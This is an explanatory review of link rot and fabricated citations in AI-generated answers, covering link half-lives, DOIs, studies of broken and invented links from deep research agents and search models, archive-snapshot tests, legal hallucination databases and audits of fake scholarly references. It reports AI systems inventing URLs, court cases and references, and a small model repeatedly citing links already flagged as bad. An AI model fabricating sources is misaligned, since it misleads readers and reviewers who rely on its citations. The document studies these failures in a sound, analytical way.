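Pages that people chose to cite are a different population. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, Harvard's summary of the New York Times study, reports that dead links rise almost linearly with age, without the steep early losses in Pew's data. If the researchers tested the links in about 2020, the figures for 1998 and 2008 correspond to half-lives of 12 to 15 years, not far from D-Lib's ten. Reporters and librarians probably avoid many of the pages that are likely to vanish within months. The scientific articles from 2012 lost links faster. In less than two years, 13% of the arXiv links died, which implies a half-life of at most 10 years, and 22% of the Elsevier links died, which implies one under 6.

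It also matters whether anyone repairs broken links. Only 11% of the reference links that Pew tested on Wikipedia were dead, partly because Wikipedia's community replaces broken links with archived copies. Publishers rarely do this for old articles, and nobody is likely to do it for an AI's answer once a user has saved it or pasted it into a report. An AI also usually has to cite a deep link to support a specific claim, and deep links stop working sooner than links to front pages.

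### DOIs and other persistent identifiers

The Hiberlink studies left out references to journal articles because publishers already have a remedy for link rot in those references, the digital object identifier (DOI). A DOI is a permanent code for an article or other work. When a reader follows a DOI link, a central service redirects the browser to the address the publisher last registered for that code. If the publisher moves the article and updates the record, existing DOI links still work.

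A DOI guarantees a lasting reference to the same work, but it leads to a copy only as long as somebody keeps the work online and the DOI's record up to date. Jones and colleagues note that publishers have a strong incentive to do this because they want people to use their collections. The owner of an ordinary website cited in a footnote has no such incentive. Content drift is also a minor concern for journal articles, since a published PDF seldom changes. Services such as Portico and CLOCKSS keep separate copies in case a publisher's site disappears.

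Web addresses designed to be permanent can still fail. The D-Lib articles contained 15 DOIs that led outside the magazine, and all of them worked. They also contained 89 persistent URLs (PURLs), an older scheme based on the same idea, but only 57% of those worked. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an identifier's reliability depends on its upkeep.

Authors also copy addresses from their browsers instead of using DOIs. *Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* describes research by Van de Sompel, Klein and Jones that found a significant number of such references. The post's own description of that research used a browser address instead of a DOI, and the link broke. The post's link to an account of a 2015 DOI outage also broke. That account was on the website of Crossref, an organization that registers DOIs.

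Universities and research institutes run online repositories so that papers and data stay available. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, found that more than a fifth of European repositories were dead. Some had closed for good, and others, which they call "zombies", had reopened at a new address, often without redirecting visitors from the old one. About 12,000 scholarly works cited or used material at repository addresses that no longer work.

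Macgregor and Davidson counted repository addresses, not DOIs, so their figures don't show how many DOIs no longer work. But when a repository closes, the DOIs for its contents lead to a dead address unless someone moves the files and updates each DOI record. The researchers also found recent papers citing repositories that had gone offline before the papers were published, which they call "dead on arrival" referencing.

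## How often do links in AI answers fail?

In studies from 2026, the share of broken links in AI answers ranged from almost zero to nearly one in five. The studies tested different systems and defined "broken" differently. Some researchers counted only pages that a server reported as missing, while others counted every page that a program failed to open. The links also differed in age when researchers tested them.

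### Systems from 2025

Rao and colleagues made the widest comparison, in two parts. In the first, they used DeepResearch Bench (DRBench), a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English for which other researchers had collected reports from 23 AI systems in 2025. They analyzed the reports of ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They dropped the rest, mostly because the text was missing, there were too few links or the link data looked wrong. The paper gives a total of 53,090 links for DRBench, but the ten systems account for only 23,269, so the larger number probably covers all the collected reports.

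The second part of the study used ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Three models with web search produced 168,021 links in response.

Each link then went through the same steps:

1. A program requests the address. It first asks only for the status code and requests the full page if the server refuses.
2. A 4xx or 5xx error code, a timeout or a failed connection makes the link "non-resolving". The exception is code 403, the usual sign of a bot block.
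3. The program looks up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine. If a snapshot from any date exists, the link is stale.
4. If there is no snapshot, the researchers call the link "hallucinated", though a missing snapshot does not prove that a page never existed.

These are the results for DRBench:

| System | Links | Non-resolving | No snapshot | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
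| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
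| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The first two are deep research agents. The other eight are search-augmented models, which answer a question after a single round of searching. Rao and colleagues pooled the links in each group and found that 16.2% of the agents' links did not resolve, compared with 6.8% of the search-augmented models' links.

Much of that gap comes from Google's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links and had by far the highest failure rate. OpenAI's agent had a failure rate of 10.1%, only a little worse than the weakest search-augmented models, and 3.5% of its links had no snapshot, compared with an average of 4.8% for search-augmented models. Two agents are too few to show that deep research itself produces more broken links. The paper's significance tests also treat every link as independent, although the links all come from answers to the same 100 questions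 and a single report can cite one dead website several times.

The researchers suspect that a multi-step agent may combine parts of addresses it has seen into a new one that looks valid but doesn't work. OpenAI's agent might avoid this by citing only pages it has opened. They could not test either idea because neither company discloses how its agent builds citations.

The stale links have two possible explanations. Rao and colleagues attribute them to search services that still list dead pages. Some links may also have died after the reports were written, since the DRBench reports dated from 2025 and the study came out in April 2026. With a half-life of ten years, about 5% of links die in nine months, which is close to the stale share for both agents and both Claude models. But the share was only about 1% for Google's two search-augmented models, so age can't explain all of the differences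 between systems.

### What the ExpertQA figures measure

The ExpertQA test included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also in DRBench, and two models newer than those in DRBench, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest share of non-resolving links at 4.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 8.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9.4%. Reddit supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's links and blocks programs that send many requests, so the researchers opened a few of these links by hand, found that they worked and counted all of them as live. Without Reddit, GPT-5.1's rate is 10.4%, the highest of the three.

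These rates probably describe the links that search tools return better than the links that appear in answers. For ExpertQA, the researchers took the links from the part of each response that records the search tool's results. GPT-5.1's average of 46 links per question, for instance, comes from OpenAI's list of sources consulted, and a reader would see only some of those links.

The failure rates also include some pages that work. In the main count, a link was classed as non-resolving if the connection failed. Rao and colleagues used an automated browser to reopen 600 addresses that a simple request could not classify. Of those that had failed to connect the first time, 52% were on working sites.

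Failure rates ranged from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology. Classical studies, medicine and literature were also near the top, and architecture and journalism near the bottom. The theology figure is based on relatively few links, and its margin of error runs from 8.1% to 14.6%.

Broken links matter more in medicine, where a wrong answer can harm someone, and about 10.8% of medical links did not resolve. The researchers suggest that health organizations often revise or move their pages as clinical guidelines change. Such changes should affect all three models, but the rate was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Which pages each search service chooses, or how those sites treat automated requests, probably matters at least as much as the field. Claude's rate for mathematics was only 4.0%.

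### Newer models

All of these systems were out of date by the end of 2026. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested a later generation, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They built their own research agent, ran it with 14 models and took some of their questions from the same DeepResearch Bench. A program then tried to load every cited page. A link counted as working only if it returned readable content, so paywalls and bot blocks counted as failures.

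Between 94% and 100% of the links from each of the 11 commercial models worked. GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks, while the two Gemini models had the lowest shares of working links, at 94.1% and 94.7%. Two of the three open models did much worse, with failure rates of 19% for Llama 4 Maverick and 16% for OSS-120B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in both studies, and its failure rate was 9.4% in one and 1.1% in the other. The difference must come from the methods, so it doesn't show that newer models have largely solved the problem. Onweller and colleagues checked links that the model had put into a finished report, whereas the ExpertQA count included everything the search tool returned. A model that gets an error when opening a page will presumably cite something else.

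Onweller and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with between 2 and 150 tool calls (searches and similar actions). At least 92% of links worked at every setting, with no clear trend, which is evidence against the idea that errors in addresses build up over many steps. However, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell as the number of calls rose, and across the commercial models it was only 39% to 77%. For these systems, a reviewer checking a newly generated report is far more likely to find a working page that doesn't support the claim than a dead link.

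### Links in real conversations

Amani, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) studied more ordinary use in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had exported from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts and donated for research. They also sent 1,000 of the donated prompts to newer models through the companies' APIs.

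They counted a link as dead only if the server returned a 404 or a 410, the code for a page that is gone for good. Timeouts, bot blocks and server errors went into an "unknown" category. The table combines their counts of dead links with and without a snapshot:

| System | Links cited | Dead | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, donated conversations | 168,510 | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Claude, donated conversations | 5,668 | 2.9% | 9.2% |
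| DeepSeek, donated conversations | 7,610 | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Grok, donated conversations | 1,950 | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3, same prompts | 534 | 0.7% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same prompts | 6,790 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.3, same prompts | 4,406 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

These figures are lower bounds, since some of the unknown links must be dead too. The donated conversations also mix old and new links. The ChatGPT conversations go back to 2023, so part of its 3.5% is ordinary decay, which may be why GPT-5.3 did better on fresh prompts.

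Almost all the links came from search results. About 5% of ChatGPT's did not, and the researchers assume that the model wrote them from memory. Of these, 1.7% were dead, compared with 3.6% of those from search results. The links from memory led mostly to big, established sites, above all Wikipedia. Claude's links from memory were dead more often than its links from search (9.7% against 2.5%), though only 259 of its links were from memory.

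Most of the dead links ChatGPT got from search had no snapshot, so they counted as "hallucinated". But the search tool had supplied these links, which suggests that the label is sometimes wrong.

### The Tow Center test

An earlier test produced far worse results. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The excerpts were easy to trace, because a Google search for any of them returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to the center's report in the Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

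The beta version of Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, from 200 prompts. More than half of Gemini's responses also cited fabricated or broken URLs, while the other six tools had this problem far less often. Grok 2 tended to link to a newspaper's home page instead of the article. A link checker would count such a link as working, but it is little use to a reviewer.

Grok's rate in the donated conversations was 0.5%, about 150 times lower than in the Tow Center's test a year earlier, but the tasks were different. The Tow Center asked for the address of a particular article, and some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers. A tool that could not find the article had to report that or guess the address. In an ordinary conversation, the model can cite whatever its search returns. Some of the donated conversations also used Grok 3, so the difference in tasks probably explains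 much of the gap.

### When a failed request is not a dead link

Any automated count of failed links depends on how it treats pages that a program can't open. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations from search-augmented models, reports an attempt to download 396,670 cited pages that yielded usable text for only 58.3% of them. The most common obstacles were bot blocks, pages that need a browser to run their scripts, and PDFs, which the program was not designed to read. Forums failed most often and news sites least. Counting all of these failures as dead links would give a rate of 42%, several times too high.

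Soft 404s cause the reverse error, so some of the "working" links in the studies that rely on status codes lead to nothing useful.

### Dead on arrival

A link can be dead before the reader first sees it. AI search usually has two stages, as *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) explains. A search service returns a ranked list of addresses with short excerpts, and a separate program then loads the pages. The list comes from an index that the service built from earlier visits to the web. If a page has disappeared since the last visit, its address and excerpt remain in the index until the service detects that the page is gone. A model that cites from the excerpt without loading the page will pass the dead link on to the reader.

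Page requests regularly fail for programs that load web pages. *PatchScout* (2026) describes an agent that collects data by searching the web and exploring from what it finds. About 19% of its nearly 345,000 page requests failed. A third of those failures, or roughly one request in 16, were 404 errors, which means the server could not find the page.

An experiment published in October 2026 shows the delay directly. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an ordinary person can get AI search tools to cite a new post. They wrote 27 articles on three topics (an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion) and posted them on nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and several Chinese sites. They then asked ten AI search tools the same questions every day for 15 days, and deleted all the articles after the queries on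 day 11.

The number of citations fell after the articles were deleted, but not to zero. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept on days 12 to 15, and several other tools occasionally cited deleted articles. Citations of the opinion articles had stopped by day 12. For the invented product, Alibaba's assistant Qwen provided the citations before the deletion, while Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao provided those after it. A tool can apparently start citing an article after it has been deleted.

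Liu, Hong and colleagues suggest that the cause is cached copies or slow updates to the search index. They stopped after four days, so the experiment doesn't show how long a deleted page can go on being cited. It was also a single run with new articles, and search engines may revisit new pages on a different schedule from old ones. Still, the researchers knew exactly when each page had disappeared, so they could rule out the possibility that these links died after the answer was written.

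The AI company can also break a link to a page that is still online. Gemini sends some of its links through a Google redirect service, so the reader gets a temporary address that forwards to the real one. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and reports that 1.8% of all the citations collected were these redirects. Some had expired by the time the researchers tried to follow them. The link title still named the website but not the page, so a reviewer with an expired redirect would have to search the site for the right article.

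### A report with 41 links

Links that work on the first day then decay like any others. No one has yet followed a set of links from current AI reports for several years, so the following is an illustration and not a measurement. It takes the average OpenAI Deep Research report in DRBench, with 41 links, and assumes that all of them work at first and that they have the ten-year half-life of the links in D-Lib Magazine. After two years, the expected number of dead links is

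$$41\times\left(1-2^{-2/10}\right)\approx 5.3$$

After five years it is 12.

The half-life is the weakest assumption. Zhang tested the web addresses cited in AI answers from 2023 and found that 11.8% had stopped working after three years. That implies a half-life of about 17 years, at which the report would lose three links in two years. The web addresses in Elsevier articles from 2012 failed faster, with a half-life under six years. At that rate, the report would lose more than eight links in two years.

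A report as a whole is more fragile than any one of its links. If $n$ links fail independently, each with half-life $h$, the chance that all of them still work after time $t$ is

$$2^{-nt/h}$$

The chance that all $n$ links still work falls to one half when $t=h/n$, where $h$ is the half-life of a link. For 41 links and a ten-year half-life, that is about three months. For the 113 links in an average report from Google's agent, it is about a month. Links to the same site often fail together, which would tend to make the first loss come somewhat later. But losses also tend to come early in a page's life, which would make it come sooner.

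Which links fail matters more than how many. Five dead links may not hinder a reviewer if other sources support the same claims, but they may include the only source for the report's main conclusion.

### Checking links before the reader sees them

Rao and colleagues also built a remedy for links that are broken from the start. Their tool, urlhealth, is an 83-line program that an AI model can call while it writes. It requests an address and returns one of four labels:

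- "Live" means that the server returned a 200.
- "Dead" means a 404 for an address that has a snapshot in the Wayback Machine.
- "Likely hallucinated" means a 404 for an address without a snapshot.
- "Unknown" covers every other result, including bot blocks and failed connections.

Three models received the tool and 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Each model could check its links, replace the bad ones and check again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took four rounds, and GPT-5.1 took two. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write its answer first and check it in a separate step, because Google's interface did not allow a model to use search and an outside tool at the same time.

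The share of links labeled dead or likely hallucinated fell in all three models:

| Model | Before | After | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is clear, but its size is less certain. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper puts 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links in the two bad categories rather than 0.6%, perhaps because it includes addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% is also odd, because it is almost twice the model's rate in the main study even though urlhealth's definition of a broken link is narrower. The model also listed far fewer links per question with the tool (11) than in the main study (46), so part of the improvement may come from a stricter choice of sources.

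The unknown links leave a larger gap in the count. In the browser test of 600 such links, 11% were dead. If the same rate holds here, between 1% and 2.5% of each model's links were dead but undetected. For all three models, that is more than the remaining failures the tool counted. A human reviewer could open most of the other unknown links, since they were usually on working sites that block programs or charge for access.

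A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still not live. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 48 likely fabricated links remained at the end. Developers could instead have ordinary software remove flagged links, though this would leave some claims without a source. Rao and colleagues suggest letting a model cite only pages it has visited.

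Neither approach slows later decay. If a share $W_0$ of the links works on the day of the answer, the share that works after $t$ years is

$$W(t)=W_0\cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

A check raises $W_0$ but doesn't change the half-life $h$. Suppose it raises the share of working links from 90% to 99%, and the half-life is ten years. The share will fall back to 90% after about 16 months. After ten years, about half of the checked report's links will work, compared with 45% for the unchecked report.

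The check is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and many readers will open a link soon after the answer arrives, if at all. But an auditor who comes years later needs a copy of the page, and urlhealth looks for existing snapshots without saving new ones.

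## Can a checker tell a vanished source from an invented one?

A reviewer who finds a dead link in an AI's answer needs to know whether it is stale or fabricated. If the page existed when the model cited it, the claim may still be well founded, and someone may have a copy. If the page never existed, the claim has no source, and the reviewer has reason to distrust the other citations too. Rao and colleagues point out that fixing fabricated links means changing how the model produces addresses, while fixing stale links means using a fresher search index or checking links before the answer goes out.

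Decay also makes it easier to explain away invented citations as time passes. Suppose a system writes 100 links, of which three are invented and 97 lead to real pages with a half-life of ten years. On the first day, only the three invented links are dead. After three years, about 18 of the real pages have disappeared too, so a company that blamed decay for all 21 dead links would be right about 18 of them. Someone who cited a real page in good faith may also later be accused of making it up.

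### The snapshot test

Rao et al. and Amani et al. both counted dead links with an archived snapshot as stale and those without one as hallucinated. A snapshot is good evidence that something was once at the address, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nothing was.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of hallucinated links as conservative lower bounds, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they count real pages the archive never crawled as hallucinated, which makes the rates too high. A gap in the archive can only remove evidence that a page existed, so they are wrong to write elsewhere that gaps can cause hallucinated links to pass as stale. An invented address would pass as stale only if the archive held a snapshot for it, such as a saved soft 404. Amani and colleagues also use the phrase "lower bound", though they add that a link without a snapshot is only "likely, rather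 than definitively" hallucinated.

Some errors make the rates too low. An invented address on a site that returns soft 404s counts as a working link, and in Zhang's test 13.1% of websites responded this way. Sites that block programs can also hide invented addresses. Rao and colleagues counted nearly all 403 pages as live after their browser test, but the browser displayed the actual page in only 15.9% of cases. In another 83.8% it reached a paywall or a bot block, which shows that the site was running but not that the cited page existed. In their larger test, 6.6% to 17.0% of links returned a 403, depending on the model, so a fair number of these could be invented.

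### Correcting for missing snapshots

If we know how often archives hold a copy of a real page that has died, we can estimate how many real pages the test mislabels. Let $N$ be the share of links that don't resolve, $s$ the share that don't resolve but have a snapshot, and $c$ the share of dead real pages that have a snapshot. The stale links that the test finds are only a fraction $c$ of all the real pages that died, so

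$$\text{real dead links}=\frac{s}{c}\qquad\text{invented links}=N-\frac{s}{c}$$

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* supplies a value for $c$. Its researchers looked up the web addresses from the Pew study in the Wayback Machine and found that, of all the addresses, 26% were dead and 16% were dead but archived. That makes $c$ 16/26, or about 0.62. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had $N$ = 18.5% and $s$ = 5.2%, so about 8.5% of its links were real pages that had died and about 10% were invented. The uncorrected test puts the invented share at 13.3%.

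The same analysis gives two other values of $c$. For general web pages alone, 13 of every 27 dead addresses had a snapshot, so $c$ is 0.48. For links in New York Times articles from 2013, the figure was 38 of 40, or 0.95, though the researchers warn that their sample favored archived pages. The table applies all three values to the systems that Rao and colleagues tested on DeepResearch Bench.

| System | No snapshot (uncorrected) | Invented if c = 0.95 | Invented if c = 0.62 | Invented if c = 0.48 |
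|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5% | 3.2% | −0.6% | −3.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.1% | −2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Four GPT models with search | 5.4–8.8% | no change | no change | no change |

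At 0.62, archive gaps can account for every unarchived dead link from OpenAI's agent and nearly all of those from the two Claude models. The conclusion that all systems fabricate at least 3% of their links therefore depends on an assumption about how complete archives are.

The correction assumes that archives hold the pages an AI cites at the same rate as the pages in Pew's sample, but nobody has measured whether they do. The assumption can't hold for every system, because it produces some negative estimates of invented links. For the estimate for OpenAI's agent to be zero or more, $c$ must be at least 6.6/10.1, or 0.65. AI search tools may favor well-known pages, which archives visit more often. If $c$ is well above 0.65, the estimate for OpenAI's agent again includes some invented links.

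The result for Google's agent is more robust. Its dead links could all have been real pages only if $c$ were as low as 0.28. Allowing for soft 404s would also raise the estimate, from about 10% to between 11% and 12% if invented addresses are spread across websites like those in Zhang's test.

The chance that a dead link with no snapshot was invented depends on which system wrote it. At a $c$ of 0.62, the chance is about three in four for Google's agent and close to zero for OpenAI's. At a $c$ of 0.95, it is 98% for Google's and 90% for OpenAI's. A tool that labels every such link "likely hallucinated" leaves out this difference.

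The four GPT models together had about 109 non-resolving links, and none had a snapshot. If even ten of those links had once led to real pages, the chance that all ten lacked a snapshot would be less than one in ten thousand at a $c$ of 0.62. Rao and colleagues conclude that these models fabricated every broken link, perhaps because they wrote addresses without relying on search results.

That may be right, but a measurement error could produce the same pattern. The researchers used a program to extract the addresses from each answer. If the program cut an address short or included a stray character, the request for the live page and the archive lookup could both fail, and a real link would be counted as invented. A zero across four models from one company is odd enough to justify opening those 109 links by hand.

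### A fabrication rate that fell from 17% to 0.14%

An extraction fault of this kind can ruin a study. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, examined 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers on large language models and generative AI. A program extracted the citations from PDFs and looked up any DOI or arXiv number. If a citation had neither, the program searched for its title in two bibliographic databases and scored the closest match from 0 to 100, based on how many characters differed. The study labelled citations "phantoms" if they scored below 50 or their DOI returned a 404.

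The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported 939 phantoms, or 17.0% of all the citations. İlter suggested that AI tools were behaving like "lazy research assistants" that found the right titles but made up the identifiers. The paper also calculated that, at this rate, the share of verifiable citations in the literature would halve in fewer than four generations of survey papers.

The revised version found that none of the 939 phantoms was a fabrication and that the true rate was 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The first figure was about 120 times too high.

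Much of the problem was visible in the original numbers. İlter had classified 737 of the phantoms as "syntax errors", meaning real papers whose citations the PDF extraction had garbled. Another 154 had a DOI that didn't resolve, but at least 33 of those DOIs were incomplete, including 29 that were cut off after the "ar" in "arXiv". Only 48 citations, less than 1% of the total, had no recognizable match, and those also turned out not to be fabrications.

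The phantom rate also stayed flat for 16 months. İlter interpreted this as an equilibrium between the speed of AI-assisted writing and the limited time of human reviewers, but a program that garbles a constant share of citations would produce the same flat rate. A further 1,780 citations could not be classified. İlter assumed that 30% of these were also invalid, which raised the estimate to 26.7% and made the 17% look like a lower bound.

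An arXiv paper has one general address, which always leads to the newest version, and a separate numbered address for each version. Citations of the 17% figure from early 2026 that used the general address now lead to the corrected version, which gives 0.14%. A reviewer who opened that page to check an AI's answer could reasonably suspect that the AI had made up the 17%. The numbered address of the first version still leads to the original claim.

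### Court cases

It is easier to prove that a source was invented when there is a complete list of real ones. Nobody has such a list for the web, but courts come close to having one for published cases. A citation to a published American case gives the volume and page of a printed series called a reporter, which anyone can check. If a different case is on that page, and no case of the cited name turns up elsewhere, the lawyer cannot claim that the source has since vanished.

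Free tools have made this check fast. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. A flagged citation may be real but missing from the database, so someone has to follow it up. The service also can't tell whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for.

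Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving such inventions. He includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by an AI, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed cases. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

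The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. He attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and considers the total fairly small.

Part of the fall may reflect delays in adding cases, though. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. That is over 230 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added many older cases later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. The database also can't include fabrications that nobody noticed or that a court never wrote about.

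The entries show much more reliably whether a cited case exists than where it came from. In 50 consecutive entries from January 2026, only two name an AI product, and the rest list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Judges usually infer that AI was involved because the case doesn't exist and the filing looks like other AI-written filings. For whoever decides the dispute, the missing case matters more than the tool. Charlotin also records a remedy that avoids the question. A federal court in Montana ordered a self-represented man to file paper copies of every authority he cited.

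A register works only if invented sources stay out of it, and legal publishers nearly failed at this in the first prominent case. When Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, he attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling. The copy had a watermark telling readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, loaded the full text of the fake opinion and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, by the same account, both companies had added a disclaimer and replaced the text with an image, which readers could see but not search or follow links from.

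Both databases now put a warning at the top of any decision that discusses invented authority. They keep the false citation, since it is part of the court's record, but try not to link it to anything. An invented case may have the volume and page number of a real one, though, and both databases have occasionally linked the fake name to the real case. Lexis is planning labels to identify the kind of invention, such as a fictional case, a real citation with a fictional name, or a fictional quotation from a real case.

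In early June 2026, the warning appeared on 889 decisions in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw, while Charlotin had listed 1,058 U.S. cases. The precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. Other courts have cited *Mata v. Avianca* more than 260 times, but UNC Law Library found only one that cited *Varghese*, the fake opinion, and it did so as a warning.

### Scholarly references

Journal articles have registers too, but there are several, and all are incomplete. The most careful way to use them is to look for a contradiction as well as a missing entry. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit for *The Lancet* in which a Columbia University team took this approach. The researchers examined 97.1 million references that included a DOI or a PubMed number. They checked whether the identifier led to the article named in the reference,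 and if it didn't, they searched for the title in four databases. They counted the reference as an error if they found the title in any of them, and as fabricated if they didn't.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented, all on the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. The system's precision was 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven was probably a false alarm. The researchers can't tell how many came from AI, because companies that sell fraudulent papers also make up references.

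Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided judging individual references. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. A small share had no match even before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors and works that the databases don't list. The researchers treated that share as the normal error of their method and counted only the increase since then:

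$$\text{invented share}=u_{\text{now}}-u_{\text{before}}$$

Here $u$ is the share of references without a match. This is a simplified version of their full model, which is a regression. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

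This design would have protected İlter from the first version's mistake, since a garbling rate of 17% both before and after ChatGPT cancels out. But it depends on the normal error rate staying constant. If authors now cite more software pages or very recent preprints that databases don't yet list, some of the increase doesn't come from invented citations. Zhao and colleagues found larger increases in fields where more papers show signs of AI writing, which supports their interpretation.

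The two audits give very different counts for PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references there for August 2025 alone, twice what the Columbia team found in just over three years. The Columbia team could check only references with an identifier, which invented references may often lack, and it required two separate failures before calling a reference fabricated. Its count is therefore best taken as a minimum. The figure from Zhao and colleagues is an estimate for a whole collection and doesn't show which references are invented.

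In smaller audits, people have made the final decision. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used a program to flag unmatched reference titles in 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences, then checked the original PDFs and searched the web before calling a reference invented. They confirmed at least one invented reference in each of 20 papers from 2024 and 275 papers from 2025. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 references as invented but found that most of the suspicious ones were not.

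The manual step is necessary because automatic checkers raise so many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references, of which 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious errors. Each checker wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. RefChecker missed only one of the bad references but flagged 36 of the sound ones.

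Such a tool would be nearly useless on its own where invented references are rare. If ten of 1,000 references were invented, RefChecker, at its rates in this test, would flag nearly all ten along with about 500 of the 990 real ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

Yet RefChecker's developers used it for a large audit with believable results. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran it on accepted papers from four leading computer science conferences and found that usually fewer than 1% of references were likely inventions. They counted a reference only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and ignored wrong years, venues and minor name variants. They also used web search to recheck unresolved references. These two steps presumably removed most of the false alarms that Badalova and Mayr saw. Even by this strict standard,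 about one in twenty 2025 papers from two of the conferences had at least two likely inventions. Scanning one conference's papers cost about four cents per paper.

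## Does a page that still loads still support the claim?

To measure silent drift, a researcher needs to know what a page said when the AI cited it. Zhang had that information and revisited the sources of AI answers from 2023. The study seems to be the longest follow-up of AI citations so far.

The answers come from ExpertQA. The experts who wrote its questions also judged whether the cited sources supported the claims, and the dataset stores a passage from each source as evidence. Zhang kept a claim-source pair only if an expert had found that the source completely or partially supported the claim, and if the stored passage had at least 100 characters. That left 6,156 pairs, which cite 4,795 web addresses.

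Since every pair began with some support, a loss of support can't be the AI's original mistake. For the same reason, the study can't show how often AI systems cite pages that never supported their claims.

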